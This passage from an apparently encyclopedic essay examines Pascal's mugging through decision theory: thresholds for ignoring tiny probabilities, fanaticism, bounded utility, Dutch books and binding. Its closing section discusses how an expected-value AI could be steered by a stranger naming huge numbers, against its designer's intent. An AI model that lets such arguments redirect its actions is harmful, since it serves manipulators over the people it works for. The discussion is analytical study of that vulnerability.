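| Model 2 | 49% | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 2% | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Average distance | | 102.49 | 98.02 | 102.49 |

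You could then ignore Events 1 and 3 and treat Event 2 as certain, although you give only 2% credence to the one model that supports it.

Kaczmarek therefore revises the criterion. An outcome is outlandish if it occurs only in models that you scarcely believe and that together receive a tiny share of your credence. The garage disaster is not outlandish, because you give half your credence to string theory. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely, but it can happen in the models you believe, whereas the mugger's magic cannot.

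This handles the physics, but it brings back a threshold and the problem of dividing up possibilities. "A tiny share" has to mean something like a probability below t, now applied to models instead of outcomes. The models must also leave some matters open. If they described the atmosphere in enough detail to settle next week's weather, snow would occur only in models that together receive very little credence, and Moonshot would be as easy to ignore as Mugger. Kaczmarek's verdicts therefore depend on models that specify the laws of nature and the general course of history but not the weather.

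Fitelson and Thomason (2008) warn in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* that leaving such theories out can seriously distort Bayesian reasoning. Pascal can avoid this by ignoring magic when he decides but not when he weighs evidence. If the mugger then tore open the sky, models with magic could gain enough credence to be included in his decision, so Pascal would not be stuck like Yudkowsky's Muggle.

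### A mugger without magic

A mugger might claim to be a rich man who has lost his purse, rather than someone with magical powers. This claim is not outlandish, so Pascal has to consider the expected value of the offer. Kaczmarek replies that the mugger cannot keep raising the promise forever. As we understand the world, there is a limit to what one person can do, and a promise beyond that limit is outlandish.

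The limit is high, though. Suppose a stranger says he has planted explosives in a dam above a city of a million people and wants five dollars not to set them off. If you give his story a one in 100,000 chance of being true, and paying would stop him, then paying saves ten lives in expectation. The rule gives you no reason to refuse, so any reason would have to come from the evidence, such as how rarely people who can blow up dams demand so little money. Kaczmarek accepts that people can still exploit someone who follows the rule, since the warlord might be lying too. The rule only stops a liar from compensating for a less believable story by promising a larger reward.

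It also matters whether we are permitted or required to ignore outlandish outcomes. Suppose two outlandish bets are equally likely to pay, but one pays twice as much. If you may choose which outcomes to ignore, you could ignore the larger reward, count the smaller one, and choose the worse bet. A requirement to ignore both would prevent this. Kaczmarek sees the problem but still leans towards permission.

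### Martin Smith's account of normal events

The philosopher Martin Smith independently proposed a similar rule for de minimis risks, those small enough to ignore legitimately. He asks whether an event would call for an explanation. *Justification and Explanatory Normalcy* (2013), a blog post on his earlier work, contrasts a lottery ticket with ordinary perception. Your ticket will almost certainly lose, but if it wins, nothing strange has happened. If you see a cup on the table and there is no cup, something must explain the mistake, such as a hallucination or a trick.

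According to *Three conceptions of risk*, the more abnormal an event would be, the lower its risk. If a man saved a quadrillion people by magic, that would certainly need explaining, so Pascal may ignore the possibility. Smith, like Kaczmarek, allows people to ignore such risks but doesn't require them to.

Kaczmarek thinks the two accounts differ about Moonshot, and that under Smith's you may ignore the chance of saving the children. Snow at dawn in Los Angeles would plausibly call for an explanation, such as an unusual cold front, even though it fits everything we believe about the weather. If the warlord tied her promise to a lottery draw with the same odds, the result would not call for an explanation, and under Smith's account you could not ignore the chance. It is hard to see why the children's claim on your pocket change should depend on whether the outcome would call for an explanation.

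Kaczmarek's first proposal resembles the modal account of risk, on which a risk is lower the more the world would have to differ for it to happen. This gives the proposal a problem of its own, because Ebert, Smith and Durbach argue that the modal account cannot do what we need a notion of risk to do. They explore keeping both probability and normalcy.

Critics of the normalcy account object that risks add up. A thousand abnormal accidents may each be ignorable even when at least one of them will probably happen. Isaacs raised the same difficulty for probability thresholds. Martin Smith (2026), in *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk*, argues that reinterpreting the theory can partly avoid such criticisms.

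### Four agents and two offers

Low credence, bounded utility and the two rules for ignoring possibilities can all lead Pascal to refuse a mugger, but their implications differ when the chance is small and well understood. Suppose the warlord has bound herself to release medicine for three million children if a fair coin lands heads 30 times in a row. The chance is about one in a billion. At 30,000 happy days per child, the medicine is worth 9 × 10¹⁰ happy days, so the expected value of the offer is about 84 happy days.

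The table gives the most happy time each agent would give up for this, and for Bostrom's promise of 10¹⁸ days at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶:

| Agent | Thirty heads | The mugger's magic |
|---|---|---|
| Has a low credence in the mugger, otherwise maximises unbounded expected utility | 84 days | 100 days |
| Has a utility ceiling of a million days | 80 seconds | 9 millionths of a second |
| Ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 | nothing | nothing |
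| Ignores outlandish outcomes, otherwise maximises unbounded expected utility | 84 days | nothing |

If the warlord asks for a day's work, the agent with a low credence in muggers agrees, while the agent with bounded utility and the one with the threshold refuse. If she asks for one minute, the agent with bounded utility agrees too. Only the agent who ignores outlandish outcomes would work a day to help the children and give the mugger nothing.

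Having a low credence also differs from treating it as zero when the stakes or the odds change. If the mugger promises a hundred times as much, an agent with a low credence will give up a hundred times as much, while one who ignores the possibility will still give nothing. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out the drawbacks of excluding a possibility. The agent becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one at the same risk, and will not bet on the excluded possibility at any odds.

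## What it costs to accept such gambles always, or never

If Pascal accepts the odds and refuses anyway, he needs to explain how to treat small chances of great rewards in general. He might hold that such a chance is always worth taking if the reward is large enough, or that some chances are too small to be worth taking, however large the reward. Both positions have implications that are hard to accept.

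### Two claims about what rationality requires

The philosopher Christian Tarsney states the two positions as claims about rational preference. Let G be a good outcome, B a worse one and p a probability above zero.

- Fanaticism: rationality requires that, for every G, B and p, there be some outcome so good that the agent prefers a chance of p or more of getting it, with B otherwise, to G for certain.
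- Anti-fanaticism: rationality requires that, for some G, B and p, the agent prefer G for certain to a chance of p or less of any outcome whatever, with B otherwise.

Each has a counterpart about small risks of terrible outcomes, which applies to threats.

For Pascal, G is keeping his wallet, B is losing it, and p is 10⁻¹⁶. Fanaticism implies that if p stays fixed, a large enough reward should persuade him, but it doesn't imply that 10¹⁸ days is large enough. If his credence that a mugger will deliver falls fast enough as the promised reward grows, he can be a fanatic and still refuse them all.

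Anti-fanaticism does not settle the matter either, because it rules out trading only some sure goods for some small chances. An anti-fanatic might refuse to stake everyone's life on a one in a googol chance and still hand over 10 livres for a one in 10 quadrillion chance of a vast reward.

Fanaticism and anti-fanaticism can both be false. Rationality might allow either kind of preference, or allow an agent to have no preference between the sure thing and the gamble. So a proof that fanatical preferences are irrational does not establish anti-fanaticism without a further premise, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom.

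### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed. God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², then 1,000 years with a probability of 0.999³. An hour later you have made 50,000 swaps, your ticket has almost no chance of giving you any extra life, and you die that night.

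| Swaps made | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. After about 36,800 swaps, the chance of getting anything is one in 10 quadrillion, the same as Pascal's credence in the mugger.

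Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of the value of gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: for any finite reward and any probability above zero, some larger finite reward at that probability is better than the first reward for certain. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Timidity: sometimes no increase in a reward, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability, and this remains true however strictly one defines "slight".
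- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method. Suppose that a large enough increase in the reward always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. A finite number of slight falls can take the probability from certainty to any level above zero. If each step is an improvement, then by transitivity a tiny chance of the vast final reward is better than the certainty of the first one, which is the conclusion called recklessness. The proof doesn't depend on the factor of ten, because the devil can offer a googol times as many years to anyone who hesitates.

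Bounded utility and small-probability discounting both avoid recklessness by being timid, but they lead people to stop swapping at different points. Under the earlier formula, someone with a utility ceiling of a million happy days makes five swaps. She then has a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, and would not accept a 99.4% chance of any number of years, however large, in exchange. Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 makes 9,205 swaps and refuses the next.

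Recklessness makes Pascal's wager hard to resist, which is a particular problem for a victim who pays the mugger because the mugger's powers are "strictly finite". Suppose a tiny chance of some enormous finite number of happy days is better than a good life for certain. The same chance of endless happiness is better still, so it must also be better than the good life.

Doubting recklessness may not be enough to avoid it. Some philosophers propose handling uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility across the theories one takes seriously. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on this approach, anyone who gives recklessness any credence at all must be reckless.

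Bottomley and Williamson, and separately Hong, are among the philosophers who opposed fanaticism in work published in 2025. One reply, which Bottomley and Williamson discuss, is to deny that a large enough reward always makes up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds to the devil's story by saying that decision theory is a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that people can sometimes violate it without being irrational.

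This would excuse someone who stops swapping without a rule for when to stop. But the paradox does not depend on any formal theory. Anyone who thinks each swap is an improvement and the last ticket is worse than the first must give up one of these judgments or transitivity.

### Changing the scale

Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that fanaticism is easier to accept than the consequences of denying it. He considers moral value, such as the number of lives saved, and assumes that every equally good life adds the same amount.

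He gives little weight to the feeling that one should refuse long shots, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study he cites, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a safe one. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. These results show that people neglect some chances they should take seriously, but they don't show that people should take a chance of one in 10 quadrillion seriously.

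Wilkinson's argument about scale starts from a principle he calls Scale Independence. If one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when we multiply every reward in both by the same number. Now suppose that fanaticism is false, so that for some small probability and some sure good, no reward at that probability is better than the sure good. There are two possibilities:

1. Some reward at that probability is better than a smaller sure good. The ranking then depends on the scale. For example, someone with a ceiling of a million utils prefers a one in 500,000 chance of a million happy days to one happy day for certain, by 1.26 utils to 1. If we multiply both rewards by ten, she prefers the ten certain days, by 10 utils to 2.
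2. No reward at that probability is better than even the smallest sure good. Scale Independence can then hold, but there must be two higher probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no reward at the lower one is better than even a trivial reward at the higher one. With a threshold of exactly 1 in 10,000, curing one headache at those odds could be better than saving everyone alive at odds lower by one in a googol.

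Fanatics are also sensitive to tiny differences in probability, because they treat zero very differently from 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson replies that the impossible and the possible differ in kind, unlike two nearby probabilities, which differ in degree.

The objection about scale is less persuasive than the objection about sensitivity. Wilkinson finds it incoherent for additional units of moral value to count for less, since each adds one unit by definition. But an agent's utility can be bounded even if moral value is not.

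### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's next argument concerns events that a choice cannot affect. Nothing we do now can change how well the ancient Egyptians lived, so it seems absurd that their welfare should influence our decisions. Philosophers have long used this point against the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, since whether a new life raises the average depends partly on how well the Egyptians lived. Under Wilkinson's corresponding principle for gambles, Background Independence, adding the same fixed outcome to two options never changes which is better.

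If utility is bounded, whether Pascal should pay the mugger can depend on how people's lives went in ancient Egypt. Suppose he applies the earlier formula, bounded at a million utils in either direction, to the number of happy days in all of history minus the number of miserable ones. If the happy and miserable days outside the alley cancel out, the wallet is worth 1 util and the mugger's offer is worth 10⁻¹⁰ utils, so Pascal should refuse.

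Now suppose that the Egyptians suffered so much that everything outside the alley adds up to minus 30 million days. Utility is then so close to the floor that the happy day Pascal would give up is worth only about 10⁻¹³ utils. The mugger's reward would raise utility from the floor to the ceiling, a gain of two million utils. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of that gain is worth 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ utils, more than the day Pascal would give up, so he should accept the offer.

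Removing the floor makes the formula satisfy Background Independence, because a fixed background then multiplies every difference in expected utility by the same number. But without a floor, a large enough threat always succeeds.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that this difficulty is not peculiar to one formula. He combines Background Independence with two other principles:

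- Stochastic Dominance: if one option is at least as likely as another to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level, it is better.
- The Sure Thing Principle: if two options are equally good unless some event happens, then whichever is better if it happens is better overall.

With a few assumptions about how outcomes compare and compensate for one another, these principles imply fanaticism about rewards, threats, or both. So Pascal can resist both promises and threats only by giving up one of the principles or assumptions, for instance by letting events in ancient Egypt, which he can't affect, influence his choice.

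Wilkinson has a further argument addressed to people who reject fanaticism but keep Background Independence. It uses the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about than Egypt. Suppose a risky option is no better than a safe one. If your uncertainty about how much happiness the valley contained is wide enough, adding the valley to both options can make the risky one more likely to reach any given level of total value. The risky option is then better by Stochastic Dominance.

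But you also know that further research into the valley's history would reverse this judgment, whatever it found. Once you knew that history, it would no longer be a source of uncertainty, and the risky option would again be no better than the safe one. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

### Russell's objections

Russell replies that fanatics have the same problem. The Indus Valley argument assumes that one option cannot be better than another if it would be no better whatever the answer to some question. But fanaticism implies that some games, like the one Lin has a ticket for, are better than every one of their possible prizes.

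Suppose a second such game uses separate coins and pays slightly better prizes than the first. The second game is then better by Stochastic Dominance. Yet whatever prize you learn it has paid, that prize is no better than an unplayed ticket for the first game. Fanatics therefore have to reject an assumption of the argument for their own view.

Russell raises a similar objection to an argument of Beckstead and Thomas's about a distant galaxy. Suppose you can choose between two ways of creating happy lives nearby, while the number of lives in the galaxy depends on the same uncertain facts but not on your choice. The figures here are invented:

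| | 50% chance | 0.1% chance | 49.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X, nearby | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Option Y, nearby | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| X and the galaxy | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Y and the galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

X is obviously better if we count only the lives nearby. If the galaxy is irrelevant to the choice, X is still better when we also count the lives there. Then a 50% chance of 1,001,000 lives is better than a 50.1% chance of 1,000, which is the kind of trade the devil offers. The same argument with other galaxies would justify his other trades, and accepting them all leads to fanaticism.

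The argument assumes Separability, the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes their ranking, even if the background is uncertain. Russell proves that Separability contradicts Stochastic Dominance if the number of happy lives is all that matters. His proof uses the dime and penny games, in which a better gamble on each of two planets produced the same totals as a worse one.

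A fanatic could apply Separability only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which is enough for the galaxy argument. Russell accepts that this is consistent, but doubts that anything justifies the restricted principle without also justifying the unrestricted one. If distant events are irrelevant because we can't affect them, the number of outcomes they might have shouldn't matter. He concludes that the arguments for fanaticism are unpersuasive, not that fanaticism is false, and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of the available views.

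### Independent events

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024), Wilkinson restricts Separability differently, applying it only when the background is probabilistically independent of the options, meaning that learning how one turns out gives you no evidence about the other. The galaxy in the table is not independent, because it contains people exactly when X succeeds. The games on the two planets are not independent either, because they depend on the same dime. But what happened in ancient Egypt is usually independent of what our choices will lead to now. Combined with Stochastic Dominance, this weaker principle still implies fanaticism, through the same kind of widely spread uncertainty as in the Indus Valley case.

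Wilkinson also offers a reason for the restriction. If you learned exactly what happened in Egypt, you would still face the same two options, with a constant added to the value of every outcome. If one option is better whatever you learn, it should be better overall, because you are making the same comparison each time. This reasoning does not apply to Russell's pair of games, where each result of the second game leaves you comparing a different prize with a ticket for the first, so it avoids his contradiction.

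This answers Russell's demand for a justification, but the principle has consequences far beyond long shots. Wilkinson acknowledges that, with Stochastic Dominance, it implies almost all the verdicts of expected value theory. Together they would make it wrong, for example, to save 100 lives for certain instead of taking an even chance of saving 300 or none. Anyone who thinks such caution is reasonable has grounds to reject the principle, whatever they think of long shots.

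Tarsney gives an example in which distant events do seem relevant. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two spacecraft. The first will work only if one theory of physics is true, in which case the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations. The second will work only if an equally likely rival theory is true, in which case we are probably alone. Tarsney finds it reasonable to build the second spacecraft, because intelligent life will then probably survive somewhere whichever theory is true.

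The example does not refute Wilkinson's restricted principle, because the other civilisations are not independent of which spacecraft works. But it supports caring more about reaching an acceptable total than about raising the average over all possibilities, an attitude that often lies behind refusing long shots.

### Refusing every long shot

The mugger offers Pascal a small chance of a reward he would otherwise have almost no chance of getting. Many real long shots, by contrast, slightly change the probability of something that might happen anyway. Your vote, for instance, may add a tiny amount to a candidate's 50% chance of winning. If you stay home and watch television for an hour instead, you enjoy that hour whoever wins.

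People who dislike long shots will probably want a rule that covers these cases too. Tarsney calls it General Anti-Fanaticism. It requires that, for some improvement and some small probability, the agent always prefer the improvement, whatever else happens, to moving that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one. He shows that the rule conflicts with three weak principles:

- No Best Outcome: for every outcome, there is a better one.
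- Minimal Dominance: the agent prefers a better outcome for certain to a worse outcome for certain.
- Acyclicity: preferences never go round in a circle.

A version of the argument about threats replaces No Best Outcome with No Worst Outcome.

A small example shows how the proof works. Let the improvement be ten happy years and the probability 25%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the table short. You draw a card, and its suit determines how many happy years you get:

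| Ticket | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs | Spades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| D | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |

1. Imagine a ticket like A that pays nothing on hearts. If you add ten years to every suit, you get B. If you instead raise hearts from nothing to 40, you get A. The rule requires you to prefer B.
2. The same reasoning with diamonds requires you to prefer C to B, and with clubs, D to C.
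3. With spades, it requires you to prefer A to D, which completes the circle.

Given No Best Outcome and Minimal Dominance, improvement is always possible, so these preferences are strict. At a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, the preferences still form a circle, though it takes 10 quadrillion tickets. Tarsney grants that such a long circle would be hard to exploit, but he considers circular preferences a very serious drawback.

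Neither bounded utility nor Tail Discounting satisfies the general rule. Suppose that Pascal's utility is capped at a million utils and he expects 30 million happy days, with a one in a trillion chance of getting none. One more day for certain is worth about 10⁻¹² utils to him, while reducing the risk by 10⁻¹⁶ is worth 10⁻¹⁰, so he should give up the day to reduce the risk. A different cap would change the figures, but as long as he has no best outcome and prefers better outcomes to worse ones, he can't avoid all such trades without circular preferences.

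### What the mugger's victim may do

Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes but excludes both extremes, a view he calls Constrained Permissivism. People can rationally have any bounded utility function that gives better outcomes more utility, and can lack settled preferences about some extreme gambles. But they cannot rationally follow the general rule against long shots or have fully fanatical preferences, which he thinks can lead them through a series of choices to a needlessly bad result.

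This leaves a person a lot of freedom. Her utility could rise in proportion to value up to an unimaginably large number of blissful billion-year lives, and level off only after that. She could then follow expected value in any finite list of choices, though she could not intend to follow it without limit. Tarsney adds that uncertainty about the rest of the world can narrow this freedom for people who care about the total good.

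For Bostrom's Pascal, assume that the offer is an isolated event and that his credence stays at 10⁻¹⁶ however much the mugger promises. The views then have these implications:

| View | May he refuse 10¹⁸ days? | May he refuse every promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value theory, with unbounded value | No | No |
| Fanaticism alone | Not settled | No |
| Anti-fanaticism alone | Not settled | Not settled |
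| Expected utility theory, with his ceiling at a million utils | He must | He must |
| Constrained Permissivism | Yes, but he may also pay | Yes |

Constrained Permissivism allows Pascal to keep his wallet, but it does not show that his original decision to pay was a mistake. Some philosophers will think it permits too much. Russell discusses an earlier theory of Tarsney's that goes further and uses Stochastic Dominance as the only principle for comparing gambles. On that theory, accepting a fanatical gamble is neither better nor worse than refusing it.

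Who would receive the reward also matters. Monton defended discounting partly by arguing that we live only once, so we cannot expect long shots to average out over our lives. Wilkinson concedes that this seems a good reason to reject fanaticism when only a person's own life is at stake, as it is for Bostrom's Pascal. He thinks it is less persuasive for moral choices, such as the one Yudkowsky's stranger forces on his victim, because many people make such choices and some of their long shots should eventually succeed.

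That reply works better for lottery tickets than for muggers who claim magical powers. If enough people each buy a ticket in a different lottery, some will probably win, but if nobody has magical powers, a billion people who each pay a different mugger will all lose their money.

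## What being exploitable shows

Many people say they would refuse the mugger because paying him would make them exploitable. Being exploitable can mean that someone could lead them through a series of trades that leaves them worse off whatever happens. It can also mean that they would keep paying muggers for a tiny chance of a vast reward and almost certainly get nothing back. Or it can mean that anyone could control what they do by naming a large enough number. Philosophers often treat openness to a guaranteed loss as a sign of irrationality, but paying muggers does not guarantee a loss.

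### Guaranteed losses and likely ones

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how people whose probabilities do not add up can be led to accept such bets. Suppose you think the next card has a 30% chance of being a heart and a 30% chance of being a spade, but only a 50% chance of being one or the other. You would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the card is a heart, and the same for a similar ticket on spades. You would also sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the card is either. You have paid 60 cents and received 50, and your winnings equal what you owe whatever the card, so you lose 10 cents.

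You could have worked this out before anyone turned the card over. Losing 10 cents in every case is worse than not betting, whatever you believe about the card and however you feel about risk.

Suppose that Pascal gives his wallet to a different mugger every day for fifty years, 18,250 wallets in all, and that each mugger has an independent one in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering 10¹⁸ happy days. The chance that at least one delivers is about 1 in 550 billion, so Pascal will almost certainly lose everything he pays. But if one does deliver, he ends up far better off than if he had refused them all, and his expected gain is about 1.8 million utils. A householder who insures against fire for fifty years will probably lose money too, and people don't consider her inconsistent for buying the insurance.

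A Dutch book is supposed to reveal a fault in the victim's own beliefs or preferences, so the loss has to follow from those alone. The mugger can be certain of a profit if he knows that he has no powers, but that certainty depends on knowledge Pascal lacks. A card player who has seen the deck can likewise be certain of beating an opponent whose probabilities are coherent. The standard money-pump argument therefore does not apply directly to Pascal's payments.

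### McGee's bets

Other bets might still guarantee Pascal a loss, because his utility function is unbounded. Vann McGee argued to this effect in 1999. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, retell the argument with Bill Gates and a shady character named Ivan. In their story, Bill values every dollar equally. Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill an endless list of bets. Bet 1 wins $3 if the first toss is tails, and loses $1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero. Each later bet loses if the first tails comes on one particular toss, wins if it comes on the next, and is otherwise void.

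| | First tails on toss 1 (1/2) | Toss 2 (1/4) | Toss 3 (1/8) | Toss 4 (1/16) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | | $1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | | $0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | | $0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −$22 | +$45 | $0.0625 |
| Bet 5 | | | | −$46 | $0.03125 |
| All bets | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

1. From Bet 2 onwards, Bill is half as likely to win as to lose, but the prize is $1 more than twice the loss. Every bet therefore has a positive expected value, and he accepts them all.
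2. The loss on each bet is $1 more than the prize on the bet before. If the first tails comes on toss 4, Bill wins $45 on Bet 4 and loses $46 on Bet 5.
3. The same happens whichever toss it is. If the coin never lands tails, he loses $1 on Bet 1.
4. Ivan can collect his dollar without tossing the coin.

No finite number of these bets guarantees a loss. The first n together have an expected value of 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars. If Bill stops after fifty, he will almost certainly lose $1, but he has a chance of just under one in a quadrillion of winning about $3.4 quadrillion, a long shot much like the mugger's offer. Each further bet moves the big prize to a less likely toss, and if he accepts them all, no toss remains on which he could win it.

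McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. Ivan needs prizes that more than double in value from each bet to the next without end, and a bound makes this impossible. If the stakes are in utils and no prize can be worth more than a million, the list of bets stops before Bet 19, which would need a prize of 1,572,861.

In *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, Lopez-Wild attributes the loss to a difference between the whole list of bets and its finite parts. In a version with different stakes, each bet has an expected value of £1, so the first n have a total expected value of £n, but all of them together lose £1. Lopez-Wild thinks a guaranteed loss reveals irrational probabilities only if the agent could have avoided it by having better ones. Nobody can improve on Bill's probabilities for a fair coin, so his loss does not show that they are irrational. This argument does not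 defend his utilities, which McGee was criticising.

### The binding reply

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend the utilities as well. They first suppose that Bill must choose all at once which bets to accept. He can improve any finite selection by adding another bet, but that does not mean he should accept every bet. No selection is best, just as no number is best if someone offers you as many dollars as you name. Yudkowsky takes the same view in *Trust in Bayes*, where he says he could accept the first 3^^^3 bets and do pretty well.

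Stopping is harder if the offers come one at a time. Arntzenius and his co-authors illustrate this with a story called Satan's Apple, and *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) adds figures. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, at ever shorter intervals, so that he offers every piece within two minutes. Half an apple is worth half a unit to her, a quarter is worth a quarter of a unit, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 units to her.

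Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so Eve gains by taking each piece, whatever she does later. If she reasons like this every time, she eats the whole apple and loses Eden, for a total of −9. If she stopped after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly all of the apple and keep Eden.

Eve would avoid this if she could bind herself, that is, commit irrevocably to a plan such as taking a million pieces and no more. Intending to stop is not enough, because after the millionth piece she will have a good reason to take the next. The commitment must also be extraordinarily reliable. If she had an independent one in ten million chance of giving in at each later piece, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many.

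Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve cannot bind herself and is sure that her present choice won't influence later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. Such people suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". The same goes for Bill if Ivan offers him the bets in sequence. His loss shows how useful a binding commitment would have been, but not that his preferences are irrational.

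Eve's story also supports this defence. Her utilities are bounded between −10 and 1, but this does not protect her. If a disaster at the end of an infinite series proved that a utility function was irrational, hers would be irrational too, yet there is nothing obviously wrong with liking apples and wanting to stay in Eden. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* argues that agents with no obvious defect of rationality can fall into money pumps in such cases. It concludes that money-pump arguments are invalid if neither binding nor any other remedy works.

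### Does inability to bind excuse the loss?

Meacham rejects the excuse. An Eve who can bind herself has options that the original Eve lacks, so she faces a different problem, and her success doesn't show whether the original Eve chose well. Knowing everything would also help, but we don't excuse a theory's bad advice to ordinary people on the grounds that an omniscient person would have done better.

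He rejects the excuse because some rules can save even an agent who cannot bind herself. Under one of his own, cohesive decision theory, an agent should do whatever she would have bound herself to do, judged from her initial beliefs and values. This permits Eve to stop after a hundred pieces but does not require her to. A drawback is that the rule requires an alcoholic to go to a bar because the best plan is to go and not drink, even if she expects to give in once there.

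This is a serious objection to choosing one act at a time, but it does not help McGee. Meacham's rule changes how Eve acts on her preferences without changing them. If Bill followed the rule, he could keep his unbounded utilities and stop after fifty bets.

A harder case for unbounded utility involves only two choices. Russell and Isaacs return to Lin and her ticket for the St. Petersburg game. A stranger in Long Beach will swap it for a ticket to a similar game, played with a different coin, and add $100. The round trip costs only $50, so she goes. On the doorstep she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home without swapping. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won, so the trip was certain to lose her $50.

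Foreseeing this would save Lin the fare, but foresight does not prevent a loss in every such case. Suppose instead that the stranger is coming to her. He will tell her what her ticket has won, then offer to exchange it for his own, charging $100. Lin knows that, whatever she hears, she will pay for the swap. Beforehand, she would rather keep her ticket and lose $50 than make the swap and lose $100, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She could have kept both her ticket and her money by meeting him and declining the swap.

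Unlike Bill, Lin cannot plead that every plan is worse than some other, because staying at home was a good plan. Her only excuse is that she could not bind herself to make the swap. Russell and Isaacs answer that this excuse has nothing to do with infinity. If it excuses Lin, it also excuses people who lose money in finite money pumps, which undermines a standard argument for expected utility theory. Defenders of unbounded utility can still use the excuse, but then they can't use money pumps to argue against people who ignore small probabilities.

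Even if Lin's preferences are irrational, it does not follow that paying muggers is irrational. Someone whose utility is capped at 10²² also hands over her wallet for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ days, yet neither McGee's endless list nor Lin's swap can be used to exploit her. Someone who ignores small probabilities keeps his wallet, but he can still pay half a cent for chances he could have had for free.

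### A machine that anyone could steer

The complaint that strangers could control Pascal by naming large numbers does not depend on a guaranteed loss. It is a weak complaint coming from Pascal, as long as he stands by his own figures, because a stranger can steer him only towards acts he already judges best. How muggers respond once they know he pays is a separate question. The complaint is stronger coming from someone who designs a decision-maker, because a machine could follow its own standard perfectly and still do what a stranger wants instead of what its designer wanted.

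Yudkowsky had this worry in 2007 about an AI that takes the multiplication literally. He imagined a philosopher trying the mugging on it as a joke, and the AI letting a tiny chance of 3^^^^3 deaths outweigh the fate of the Earth. He wondered whether people have an instinct to resist arguments that "anyone could make". He wrote that he might have an answer if he could formalise whatever made him object.

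The story identifies a danger in one kind of design, but it does not establish that a working machine would behave this way. De Blanc's theorem suggests that a machine with unbounded utility and priors based on program length would have no defined expected utilities to compare, so its behaviour would depend on how it approximated them. The story also does not prove that the machine would be wrong to pay, because Yudkowsky starts from the conviction that paying would be wrong.

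In *No, I won't go there, it feels like you're trying to Pascal-mug me*, Rupert (2018) proposes treating exploitable reasoning as a warning sign. The proposal is based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats these probabilities as market prices and corrects any pattern in them that a trader could exploit with an efficient algorithm. Similarly, Rupert suggests that an agent should spend more computing time before acting on an argument if regularly being persuaded by arguments of that kind would let others who do not share its values exploit it. This would apply even if the agent thought such exploitation unlikely.

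Rupert offers this as a research project, and it doesn't yet specify which arguments should trigger the check. Triggering it for any argument that anyone could make would also catch a true warning about a cracked dam. More computing time might not help, since the machine might finish its calculations and still pay. The analogy with logical induction is also weakest where the mugging is most troublesome. Proofs eventually settle the bets in logical induction and expose a bad pattern, but someone who pays Yudkowsky's stranger never learns whether there was anyone to save.

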